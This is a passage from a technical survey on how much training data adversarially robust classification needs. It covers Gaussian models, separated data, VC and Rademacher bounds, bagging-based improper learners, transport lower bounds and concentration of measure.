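Ding and colleagues point out that any reversible re-encoding of the inputs leaves the lowest achievable standard error unchanged, because a classifier can undo the re-encoding first. But re-encoding can change the lowest achievable robust error, because it can change which inputs lie within ε of each other. Dan and colleagues quantified this dependence on ε for Gaussian classes.

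The usual measure of difficulty for two Gaussian classes is the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between their means in units of the noise. With means θ and −θ and noise level σ, it is 2‖θ‖₂/σ. Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r as the same distance after the adversary has moved the means as close together as it can:

r = (2/σ) · min over z of ‖θ − z‖₂, where |zᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

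For spherical noise, the adversary again does best by shrinking every coordinate of θ toward zero by ε, or to zero if the coordinate's magnitude is less than ε. The lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds r/2.

They illustrate this with a pair of distributions that works for any d, with σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. When d = 10,000, ε is 0.06. In the first distribution, every coordinate of θ is 0.06. In the second, the first coordinate is 6 and the others are zero. Both vectors have length 6, so both distributions have a standard ratio of 12 and a lowest standard error of about one in a billion. One distribution is a rotated copy of the other, so a standard learner that treats all directions alike does equally well on both.

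The adversary can erase every coordinate of the first θ, so r = 0 and no classifier has a robust error below one half. In the second distribution, it can only reduce the 6 to 5.94, so r = 11.88 and the lowest robust error is about 1.4 in a billion. The results differ because the perturbation set is a cube, which changes when rotated. If the adversary could move inputs by a fixed straight-line distance in any direction, the two distributions would be equally hard.

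This pair differs in what is achievable with full knowledge of the distribution. Dan and colleagues give an excess-error rate of e^(−r²/8)·d/n, where n is the number of examples. An adversary can shift all inputs of a class by the same vector, which turns the robust problem into an ordinary one with ratio r. Robust learning must therefore be at least as hard as that ordinary problem, and Dan and colleagues show that it is only slightly harder. Reaching the same excess error robustly then takes about e^((s² − r²)/8) times as many examples as standard learning, where s is the standard ratio.

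For the second distribution this factor is only 1.4. For the first, a weaker adversary with ε = 0.03 reduces the ratio from 12 to 6, and a robust error of 0.13% is still possible. But at the same n, well above d, the excess robust error is several hundred thousand times the excess standard error, because the adversary has halved the separation and the excess error depends exponentially on it.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, object that the gap in the number of examples needed appears only where the best robust classifier is already much worse than the best standard one. In the example with ε = 0.03, the best robust classifier's error is more than a million times as high. Many real tasks seem different to them, because the classes lie far apart and a classifier could in principle be both perfectly accurate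 and perfectly robust. They therefore studied data for which such a classifier exists.

### Classes that just fit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider two classes that a flat boundary can separate with every point at least ε away from it, using the adversary's measure of distance. The lowest possible standard and robust errors are then both zero. They also assume that the gap between the classes is reasonably wide relative to the spread of the data.

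Under these conditions, the classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap in the training data has an expected standard error of order 1/n, regardless of d. For robust error, they prove that for every learning algorithm and every n, there is a distribution in this family on which the expected error is at least of order d/n. Reaching a robust error of α can therefore take on the order of d/α examples, whereas on the order of 1/α are enough to reach a standard error of α.

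In the plane, we can picture robustness at radius ε by drawing a disc of that radius around every point of both classes. If the classes are only just separable at radius ε, the two enlarged regions touch, and exactly one straight line passes between them. A robust learner has to find that line, and can locate it only from examples at the edges of the classes. A standard learner can choose any line within the original gap, so it doesn't need these rare edge examples. In d dimensions, the number of edge examples needed to locate a flat boundary grows with d.

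Suppose instead that some room remains between the enlarged classes. Many boundaries are then robust, and the learner no longer has to find one exact position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a simple form of adversarial training for this case. The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time, finds the worst perturbation of each, and adjusts the weights if the perturbed version is misclassified. Its expected robust error is at most of the order

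(D/γ)² / n

where γ is the margin that remains between the boundary and the enlarged classes, and D is the diameter of the enlarged data. Both are straight-line distances. The dimension does not appear. Halving the remaining margin quadruples the number of examples that the bound requires, and as the margin approaches zero the bound becomes useless and the d/n result takes over.

The lower bound is weaker than the Gaussian one in that the hard distribution may depend on the algorithm and on n, so the theorem does not give one distribution that is hard for every learner. It also covers only classifiers with flat boundaries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which draw a flat boundary after transforming the data, but leave the lower bound for them open.

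The saturated photographs offer a loose parallel. At saturation level 4, the dark and light colour values are only just far enough apart to stay distinct under the adversary's perturbations, and robust accuracy is 64%. At level 8 they are more than far enough apart, and robust accuracy is 78%.

The distance between classes may not determine how hard robustness is to achieve. Xiong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure this separation on a real dataset, and one reasonable measure failed to account for differences in robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each class's images and the closest images from other classes. They then reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white MNIST digits until this distance matched that of a blurred version. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% on the blurred digits, 94.6%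 on the original ones and 98.6% on the black-and-white ones. Average distances between images do not show which individual pixels the adversary can push across a useful threshold.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether saturation helps only by leaving the adversary less room to perturb the image. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so half of each pixel's perturbation range is out of bounds in a fully binary image. Across all 3,072 colour values, this shrinks the volume of allowed perturbations by a factor of nearly 2^3,000 compared with an original photograph. But when they let the attack go out of bounds, robust accuracy on fully binary CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

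### Dimension and smoothness

In the Gaussian model, the extra data needed for robustness grows with the number of coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, looked for an effect of dimension on real images by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes and training networks on each. As resolution rose, a smaller average change per pixel was enough to create an adversarial example. At the same time, each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images, which robust classification requires. They leave open whether the data or the design of the networks causes the vulnerability.

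The number of pixels probably overstates how complicated photographs are, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its examples vary locally. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) cites estimates of about 14 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values.

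The same paper analyses data generated from k hidden factors, which a matrix W turns into d coordinates. If W stretches every factor strongly enough as d grows, a small change to the coordinates corresponds to a negligible change in the factors. The best standard classifier is then also the best robust one in the limit. This removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness for a learner that already knows the distribution, but it does not establish how many examples a learner needs to find that classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) studies network size instead of the number of examples, and finds that the size needed for zero robust error grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k rather than with d.

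Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat". They mapped each region by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the network assigned it to the class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class extended in about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, but even the best had regions of about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this excess dimension. However, the correlation would also appear if robust training reduced the dimension as a side effect, and their measurements do not show how many images a network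 would need to reduce it further.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures a dataset's label sharpness, which is high when similar images have different labels. With enough training data, the average perturbation needed to fool a classifier is at least on the order of one over the label sharpness.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow the boundary between the classes to be curved. They assume that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, that few inputs have a probability close to one half, and that the inputs cover the whole d-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero. For the best learner on the worst such distribution, they find that robust error exceeds the lowest standard error by the sum of two terms. The first falls with n exactly as in ordinary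 classification and depends on the average smoothness over all directions. The second does not shrink as n grows, and depends on ε, the least smooth direction and how much data lies near the boundary. Making the label probability smoother in every other direction reduces the first term but does not change how the second scales with ε.

In a simple case of their result, with moderate smoothness and few ambiguous inputs, the sum is of the order

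n^(−2/(2+d)) + ε

The intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 has been estimated at 35. Even if photographs filled a cube of only that many dimensions, bringing the first term down to 1% would take about 10³⁷ examples, ignoring constants. Yet networks learn to classify CIFAR-10 accurately from 50,000. Photographs must have a great deal of helpful structure that smoothness and dimension do not describe, and any realistic estimate of how much data robust classification needs would have to account for it.

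### Why no measure has won

A good measure would need only the data and ε, not a trained robust network, to predict how hard robustness is to achieve. At any finite level, saturation is a continuous, reversible change to each colour value, so it leaves the intrinsic dimension of the photographs unchanged, yet robust accuracy goes from 43% to 79%. Intrinsic dimension may well matter, but neither it nor any other property that ignores how far the adversary can move relative to the data can be the whole explanation. The intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. Salvatore and colleagues get about 10 or just over 20, depending on the method, compared with the earlier estimate of 35.

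The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio and the remaining margin both take the adversary into account and come with guarantees about the number of examples needed. But both assume simple data, with Gaussian classes for the ratio and a flat boundary between classes for the margin. Nobody knows how to calculate either number for photographs in a way that preserves the guarantee.

The amount of data that robust training needs also depends on more than whether the pixels are binary. Ding and colleagues trained on subsets ranging from 1,000 images to the full training set. On most versions of MNIST, robust test accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 images, whereas on the CIFAR-10 versions it was still rising at the full training set. Fully binary MNIST and fully binary CIFAR-10 also responded differently to more data, although the adversary is nearly powerless on both. A likely reason is that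 telling a cat from a dog in a binary image takes many examples even without an adversary, and a robust learner needs those examples too.

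## The case that the learning rule matters and the worst-case price is nil

Nobody can yet calculate from a dataset how many extra examples robustness requires, but a distribution-free guarantee doesn't need that calculation because it holds for any data distribution. For standard error, such a guarantee requires on the order of v/α examples. In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the same order is enough for robust error, against every perturbation set, if some member of the class is perfectly robust. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved this independently and also found the best possible rate when no member is perfectly robust.

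In both papers the learner takes a vote among many robustly trained classifiers. Robust empirical risk minimisation, the idealised form of adversarial training, outputs a single classifier, and for some classes it fails no matter how many examples it gets.

### When low robust training error is enough

The usual justification for robust empirical risk minimisation is uniform convergence, which means that robust training error is close to robust error on new examples for every classifier in the class at once. When this holds, the classifier that does best on the training set also does nearly as well on new data as any other in the class.

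Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal reduced the question to ordinary VC theory in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018). They replace each classifier with a "corrupted" version. If the original gives every member of B(x) the same label, the corrupted version gives x that label. Otherwise it gives a third output that always counts as wrong. The standard error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust error of the original.

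The adversarial VC dimension, a, is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. Robust empirical risk minimisation comes within α of the lowest robust error in the class, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of examples of order

(1/α²) · ( a·log(a/α) + log(1/δ) )

For half-spaces, Cullina and colleagues found that a = d + 1, exactly the ordinary VC dimension, which answered a question Schmidt and colleagues had left open. A half-space is robustly right about an example if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary by more than ε, while ordinary correctness requires only a distance above zero. The adversary therefore raises the required distance but does not give half-spaces more freedom in which examples they get wrong. The result holds whether the adversary can change each coordinate by ε or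 move the input a fixed straight-line distance.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, objected that an unchanged VC dimension does not explain why robust accuracy drops so far between training and test images. They used Rademacher complexity, which depends on the size of the weights and the data. To compute it for a class, one flips a coin for each training input, finds the member whose scores agree best with the flips, and averages that agreement over all possible flips. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the loss, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

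Yin and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers the robust complexity is never below the standard one, and that under the usual attack it generally contains an extra term that grows with d. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, worked out this term for other kinds of attack. If the weight vector has length at most W and the adversary can change each coordinate by ε, the addition is at most

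ε·W·√d / (2√n)

The factor √d comes from the sign attack, whose effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can reach W√d for a weight vector of length W. The factor disappears if the training rule keeps the sum below W, or if the weight vector has bounded length and the adversary is limited by straight-line distance. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the penalty on the weights should match the attack, and they prove that a mismatched penalty always makes the complexity depend on the dimension. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, penalising the sum of absolute weights reduced robust generalisation error.

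For linear classifiers on photographs, though, the extra term is small. The standard complexity also grows with √d, because an image with more pixels is a longer vector. If a typical colour value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard term is about 0.5·W·√d/√n, and an attack with ε = 8/255 adds roughly 3% to it. An increase that small cannot explain a robust generalisation gap of 50 points. Yin and colleagues proved that neural networks also have a dimension-dependent term, but their result is a lower bound on the complexity and does not give the size of the gap in a trained network.

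Such bounds are also logically limited in what they can show. High complexity means that some classifier in the class may look much more robust on the training set than it is, but a learner might avoid that classifier or use the class in some other way. Cullina and colleagues gave a simple example of how large the complexity can become. Their inputs are the points of a d-dimensional grid, and each classifier labels one grid point +1 and all others −1. The VC dimension is 1, since no classifier labels two points +1. But an adversary who can move one step along every axis makes each classifier vulnerable on a cube of inputs around its positive point. Moving that point can make the cube cover any chosen subset of d particular inputs, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

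### A class that no proper learner can learn

Montasser and colleagues turned this kind of example into a proof that every proper learner can fail. For a sample of n examples, they start with 3n inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The correct label for every input is +1.

Each classifier in the class is almost always right, because it labels everything +1 except for n isolated points, which it labels −1. Each of these points lies in the perturbation set of a different one of the 3n inputs, so the classifier is vulnerable on exactly those n inputs and robust on the other 2n. The class has one such classifier for every choice of n inputs out of 3n, and no two classifiers share a −1 point.

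The VC dimension is at most 1. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1, but no two classifiers in the class label the same point −1.

Suppose the data distribution is uniform over 2n of the 3n inputs, and the learner does not know which. One classifier in the class is vulnerable only on the n inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. The learner sees n examples. Even if they are all different, 2n inputs remain unseen, and half of those can occur in the data. A proper learner must output a classifier that is vulnerable on n inputs. It can choose one that is not vulnerable on the examples it has seen, but then all n vulnerable inputs are among the unseen ones, and on average half of them can occur in the data. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4.

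Montasser and colleagues show that for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They combine these constructions across all sample sizes to obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly with any number of examples. This cannot happen in standard learning, where any rule that fits the training data can learn a class of finite VC dimension.

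An improper learner can solve the n-example construction without seeing any examples, by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class. No two of them output −1 at the same input, so at least two of the three output +1 at every input, and the vote is perfectly robust. A learner that must output a single member of the class cannot use this vote, even though constructing it requires only the class itself.

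The perturbation sets in this proof are ordinary balls around each input, but the class is highly artificial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks behaves like this. The most extreme version also cannot occur with digital images. An altered CIFAR-10 picture stored as an ordinary 8-bit file has 3,072 colour values, each with at most 17 possible levels within 8 steps of the original, so the perturbation set has at most k = 17^3072 members. Montasser cites an upper bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour for a single run of robust empirical risk minimisation, which is of order v·log(k)/α, ignoring smaller logarithms. This bound is finite, but the natural logarithm of k is about 8,700. For some classes, a proper learner does need more samples by a factor of order log k, though nobody has shown that image classifiers are among them.

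### The first improper learner

In the same 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension v, whatever the perturbation set. Their learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every small subset of the training data, each containing on the order of v examples. It then builds a list of perturbed training inputs that covers every way the resulting classifiers can disagree.

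A boosting algorithm combines the classifiers. In each round it gives more weight to the altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, then adds a classifier that is correct on at least two thirds of the total weight. After enough rounds, a majority of the classifiers is correct on every altered version of every training example. The learner can remove classifiers from this collection without losing the majority, so that a small number of training examples determines the final vote. Because the vote depends on so few examples, it is unlikely to overfit the rest, which gives the bound on robust error.

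The required number of examples is of order v·v*/α, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers from the class for which every split into a first and a second group has some input that the first group labels +1 and the second labels −1. For half-spaces, v* is of the same order as v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when v = 10.

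So in 2019 it was still possible that robust learning required, in the worst case, a number of samples exponential in v. The algorithm was also impractical, needing on the order of n^v training runs. Montasser and colleagues suggested trying bagging or other ensembles instead. Bagging, a method from 1996, trains the same learner on many random resamplings of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

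### Voting over random subsamples

That suggestion turned out to be enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, which they call binomial bagging, is easier to analyse. The learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every possible subset of the training data and labels a new input by majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Each subset has equal weight, as it would if each example were kept independently with probability one half. Montasser's version draws its subsamples with replacement from initial stretches of the training data.

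Voting helps when classifiers have different weak spots. Suppose 100 classifiers are trained on different subsamples, and each has one weak spot, in a different place, within the perturbation set of a photograph of a dog. An adversary facing any one of these classifiers can always fool it, so each has a robust error of 100% on this photograph. But against the vote, the adversary must submit a single altered picture, which 99 of the 100 classifiers label correctly.

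Let f_S be the classifier trained on a random sample S. The expected robust error of one such classifier is

average over (x, y) and S of: max over z in B(x) of 1[ f_S(z) ≠ y ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses z after seeing f_S. The success of the vote depends on a similar expression, with the maximum and the average over S exchanged:

average over (x, y) of: max over z in B(x) of P_S[ f_S(z) ≠ y ]

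Here the adversary must choose one z against the whole population of trained classifiers. Montasser shows this quantity is small once n is well above v, even for classes in which the expected robust error of a single classifier never falls.

The reason is that this weaker adversary could choose one altered version φ(x) of every input x before training. Predicting y from φ(x) is then an ordinary learning problem without an adversary, and its VC dimension is at most v. A classifier that is robustly correct on its training examples is also correct on their altered versions. Standard learning theory therefore gives an average error of order v/n, up to a logarithmic factor, on the altered versions of new inputs. This holds for every φ, including the one that always picks the input on which the largest share of trained classifiers fail. The argument fails for a single classifier because the best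 attack on it depends on the training sample, so no φ fixed in advance can represent that attack.

Montasser uses a sharper version without the logarithm. The share of new examples for which one altered input fools at least a fraction θ of the classifiers is at most of order v/(θ²n). A majority vote fails only when one altered input fools at least half of the classifiers, so its robust error is at most of order v/n. This argument assumes many independent training sets, and the rest of the proof shows that resampling one training set works as well.

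### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the same rate by counting subsets. They take n training examples and assume that some member of the class is robustly correct on all of them. For each example, they run binomial bagging on the other n − 1 and check whether the resulting vote is correct on every altered version of the one left out; q is the number of examples that fail this check. Each left-out example serves as a new test example, so the expected robust error after training on n − 1 examples is the average value of q/n. The proof shows that q never exceeds 60v.

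For each example i on which the vote failed, let zᵢ be an altered input that the vote got wrong. Of the 2ⁿ subsets of the full training set, half contain example i. The classifiers trained on these subsets are right at zᵢ, because each is right on every altered version of its own training examples. The other half omit example i, and their classifiers are exactly the ones that voted when i was left out. Since that vote was wrong at zᵢ, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there.

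At least a quarter of all classifiers are therefore wrong at each zᵢ, so classifiers are wrong on average at q/4 or more of the q chosen inputs. For the average to be that high, at least 1/16 of the classifiers must be wrong at q/5 or more of them.

The VC dimension limits the members of the class to M different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, where M grows roughly like q^v instead of 2^q. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 1/(16M) of all subsets.

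But a subset can produce that pattern only if it omits every example on which the pattern has an error. A random subset omits q/5 particular examples with probability 2^(−q/5). The two estimates are compatible only if

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·M

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. For example, if v = 1 and q = 60, M is at most 61. Some pattern with at least 12 errors would then have to come from at least 1 in 976 subsets, but at most 1 in 4,096 subsets omit all 12 of the misclassified examples, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises whenever q is more than 60v.

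The proof does not use the shape or size of the perturbation sets. It needs only one altered input for each failure and the fact that robust training protects every example in its subset.

The constant 60 is loose. For v = 101 and a target of 1%, the bound on expected robust error requires about 606,000 examples, while the coin-flip construction for standard error requires at least 1,250. Both numbers grow as v/α, so in the worst case requiring robustness does not change the growth rate. No lower rate can hold for every perturbation set, because one permitted adversary cannot change the input at all, and learning against it is ordinary learning. For a particular adversary, far fewer examples can be enough. Montasser and colleagues point out that if the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can succeed, and one example shows which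 answer to give.

### When no member of the class is perfect

The proof above covers the realisable case, in which some member of the class has zero robust error. In the agnostic case there is no such member, and the learner tries to come within α of the lowest robust error in the class, R*. Robust empirical risk minimisation may then leave some of its own training examples vulnerable, so the key fact in the counting argument no longer holds.

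Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of classifiers that vote for each label, because a plain majority discards how close the vote was. They calculate these shares for initial stretches of the data of different lengths, average them, and use roughly the last third of the examples to choose the threshold at which a share becomes a label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting robust error is at most

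R* + C·( √( R*·(v + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (v + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C is a fixed constant. If R* is zero, this gives the realisable rate v/α again. Otherwise the required number of examples is at most of order v/α², the same as for standard learning. Montasser also covers the agnostic case, through an older reduction that costs extra logarithmic factors.

Other researchers had come close to a linear dependence on v by relaxing the robustness goal, but the 2026 theorems hold for the original goal.

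### The number of training runs

Exact binomial bagging trains 2ⁿ classifiers, which is more than a quadrillion for n = 50. In practice, a random selection of subsets suffices, but it must be large enough to estimate the vote accurately at every input simultaneously, because the adversary will look for an input where the estimate is wrong. The dual VC dimension determines how many subsets this takes. Montasser's algorithm needs on the order of v* + log(1/δ) runs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a similar count.

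Montasser also proved that this dependence on v* is unavoidable for learners that have access to the class only through robust training runs. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to v* − 1 runs can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has. For v = 10, 2,046 runs can be too few. In standard learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three classifiers trained on separate samples reaches the optimal rate.

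The hard classes are built so that, for any set of fewer than v* trained classifiers, there are two altered inputs with opposite correct labels, and each classifier gives both inputs the same label. The classifiers may all be confident and accurate elsewhere, but no way of combining their answers can tell these two inputs apart. Montasser scrambles the inputs so that the learner cannot use their positions to distinguish them either. More examples do not help, because the robust classifier that separates the pair is one of a huge number that fit the data equally well.

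For these classes, robustness requires no extra examples but can take exponentially more computation. More familiar classes need much less computation, because the dual dimension is of order v for half-spaces and polynomial in v for feed-forward networks whose units switch on or off. The training runs are also independent of one another, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once, whereas boosting must finish each round before starting the next.

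### Why the Gaussian lower bound still stands

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can escape a large price of robustness in the Gaussian model, while the 2026 papers prove that the worst-case price is nil. Half-spaces are the natural class for comparing these results, because the best robust classifier in the Gaussian model is a half-space. For a fixed target error and a fixed ε, the number of examples grows as follows:

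| | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | about 1 | about √d |
| Half-spaces, guarantee for every distribution | order d | order d |

Schmidt and colleagues compare the two entries in the Gaussian row. The result that robustness requires no extra samples comes from comparing the two entries in the row that covers every distribution. The two comparisons address different questions, so all four entries can be correct.

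The distribution-free guarantee applies to Gaussian data, but it is much weaker than the best guarantee possible there. Standard learning is exceptionally easy on the Gaussian clouds, and the adversary removes part of that advantage, which the hardest distributions never had.

The Gaussian lower bound also applies to voting, because a vote is a classifier built from the n examples and the bound covers every such classifier. Voting removes weaknesses that differ from one subsample to another, but not those that all subsamples share because the data never ruled them out.

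The Gaussian gap does not come from proper learning either. Cullina and colleagues had already proved a distribution-free guarantee for robust empirical risk minimisation on half-spaces, so the 2026 papers improve the rate for this class by little more than a logarithmic factor. The same pattern is stronger in the separated data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, where robust learning with a linear boundary can take as many examples as the worst distribution requires.

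Given these results, a large robust generalisation gap after adversarial training may mean that the training set is too small for any learner, as in the Gaussian model. It may also mean that the training set is large enough but the rule of outputting a single classifier uses it poorly, as in the construction by Montasser and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 curves would look the same in either case.

### From exact minimisation to deep networks

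The theorems assume that the learner can perform robust empirical risk minimisation exactly. Montasser describes adversarial training as a heuristic for it. The attack used during training may miss the worst perturbation, and the network may not fit every altered image the attack finds. Yin and colleagues report a robust training accuracy of about 96% for one residual network trained on CIFAR-10, so roughly 4% of the training images were vulnerable even to the attack used in the measurement. The counting proof requires that no training images be vulnerable. The agnostic theorem allows some, but it still requires the learner to find the classifier with the fewest, and nobody can verify that a trained network is that classifier.

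The guarantee is also far too weak to predict how a modern network will perform on a dataset of ordinary size. VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters, as Yin and colleagues note. If v were ten million, v/α for a robust error of 10% would be 100 million examples, even ignoring the constant, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. VC bounds for standard error have the same weakness, yet networks classify new photographs well. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will work on CIFAR-10, but it gives no reason to expect failure either.

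Each network in a binomial vote is trained on only about half of the images. In theory the resulting loss is at most a constant factor, but Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising at the full training set, so each member of the vote would probably be less robust than a network trained on everything. The vote could more than make up for that loss if separately trained networks have their weak spots in different places. Attacks often transfer from one network to another, which suggests that many weak spots are shared, but this does not show how many would still be shared after robust training on different subsamples.

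Hanneke and Shaeiri leave to experiments the question of whether combining adversarially trained networks in this way improves robust generalisation or reduces robust overfitting. A fair test would have to attack the vote as a whole, because perturbations computed against each network individually could overstate the vote's robustness. It would also have to compare the vote with a single network trained on all the images using the same total computation.

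## The case that some limits remain with unlimited data

Voting is guaranteed to bring a learner close to R*, the lowest robust error in its hypothesis class, but R* does not shrink as the training set grows. If the data distribution leaves every possible classifier vulnerable, neither more examples nor a better learning rule will help. This could happen because inputs of different classes lie so close together that the adversary can make them identical, or because, in high-dimensional spaces, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one.

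### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog have overlapping perturbation sets. The adversary can turn both into the same altered picture. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it is robust on at most one of the two originals. Bhagoji and colleagues turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. They pair off the inputs of one class with those of the other, at a cost of 0 if the two perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest average cost of any pairing, then

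lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

Finding C is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The formula applies to all classifiers, including one built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

As an example, put class +1 at the points 0, 3 and 10 on a line and class −1 at 1.5, 6 and 14, with all six points equally likely. A classifier that knows these positions has no standard error. With ε = 1, points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart, so 1.5 conflicts with both 0 and 3. The best pairing matches 1.5 with one of them for free and pays for the other two pairs. C is therefore 2/3, and the lowest robust error is 1/6. A classifier achieves it by giving up on 1.5 and labelling everything below 4.5 as +1. A stronger adversary creates more conflicts:

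| ε | Conflicting points | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 with 0 and 3 | 1/6 |
| 1.6 | also 3 with 6 | 1/3 |
| 2.1 | also 10 with 6 and 14 | 1/2 |

For a finite set of equally likely images, the calculation amounts to finding the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no image. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derived similar formulas and pointed out that, unlike most earlier limits, they hold even for classifiers with no standard error.

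Bhagoji and colleagues compared their bound with the errors of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap between the two widened as ε grew, especially on CIFAR-10, so conflicts between images explained less of the networks' error. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extended the method to all ten classes, where images from three or more classes can share an altered version. With ε set to a straight-line distance of 3, the CIFAR-10 training set contained about three million such triples and ten million groups of four, but including them did not raise the lower bound found from pairs alone.

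The usual adversary is much weaker. With ε = 8/255, it can move a CIFAR-10 image at most 1.74 in straight-line distance. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the measured distances between classes in standard image datasets are more than twice the usual ε. The perturbation sets of different classes therefore never overlap, so the transport bound is zero for those images. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearest image in the dataset would be robust on all of them.

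This does not prove that the classes are separate in the distribution the images came from. In the Gaussian model with d = 10⁶, σ = 15.8 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1, an adversary with ε = 1 can move both class means to the origin, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. Yet among 50,000 sampled points, even the closest two from opposite classes would differ by roughly 95 in some coordinate. Their perturbation sets would not overlap until ε reached about 47, so the bound calculated from the sample would be zero at ε = 1. Photographs are far more regular than Gaussian noise, so their classes may well be separate, but distances within a sample are weak evidence of that.

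Even with unlimited data, a robust classifier can also perform worse than an ordinary one on unaltered inputs. In the Gaussian model, it has to ignore the coordinates of θ that the adversary can erase, even though they help an ordinary classifier. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compared the average loss of robustly and ordinarily trained linear classifiers on unaltered inputs. When ε is smaller than every non-zero coordinate of θ, the extra loss from robust training first grows with n and eventually shrinks to zero. When ε is larger than all of them, the extra loss grows with every added example and levels off above zero.

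### Why a small error region can be close to almost everything

The other argument rests on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√d in size. When d is large, almost the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole.

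With d = 3,072, at least 98.6% of the sphere lies in the northern hemisphere or within 0.05 of it. All but one part in seven million lies in the hemisphere or within 0.1 of it, although two random points are usually about 1.4 apart. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the least of the sphere within a given distance, so any other such set is near at least as many points. Much smaller sets are also close to most points. Among sets that cover 1% of the sphere, the one with the least of the sphere near it is a cap around a pole, and the cap's edge is only 2.33/√d from the equator, or 0.042 when d = 3,072.

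*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a classifier's error region, the set of inputs it gets wrong. The data lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√d, however the errors are arranged. To double that limit, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to about two in a million.

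With d = 500, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The sphere's geometry explains most of why the errors were so close, since even with an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance can be at most about 0.23.

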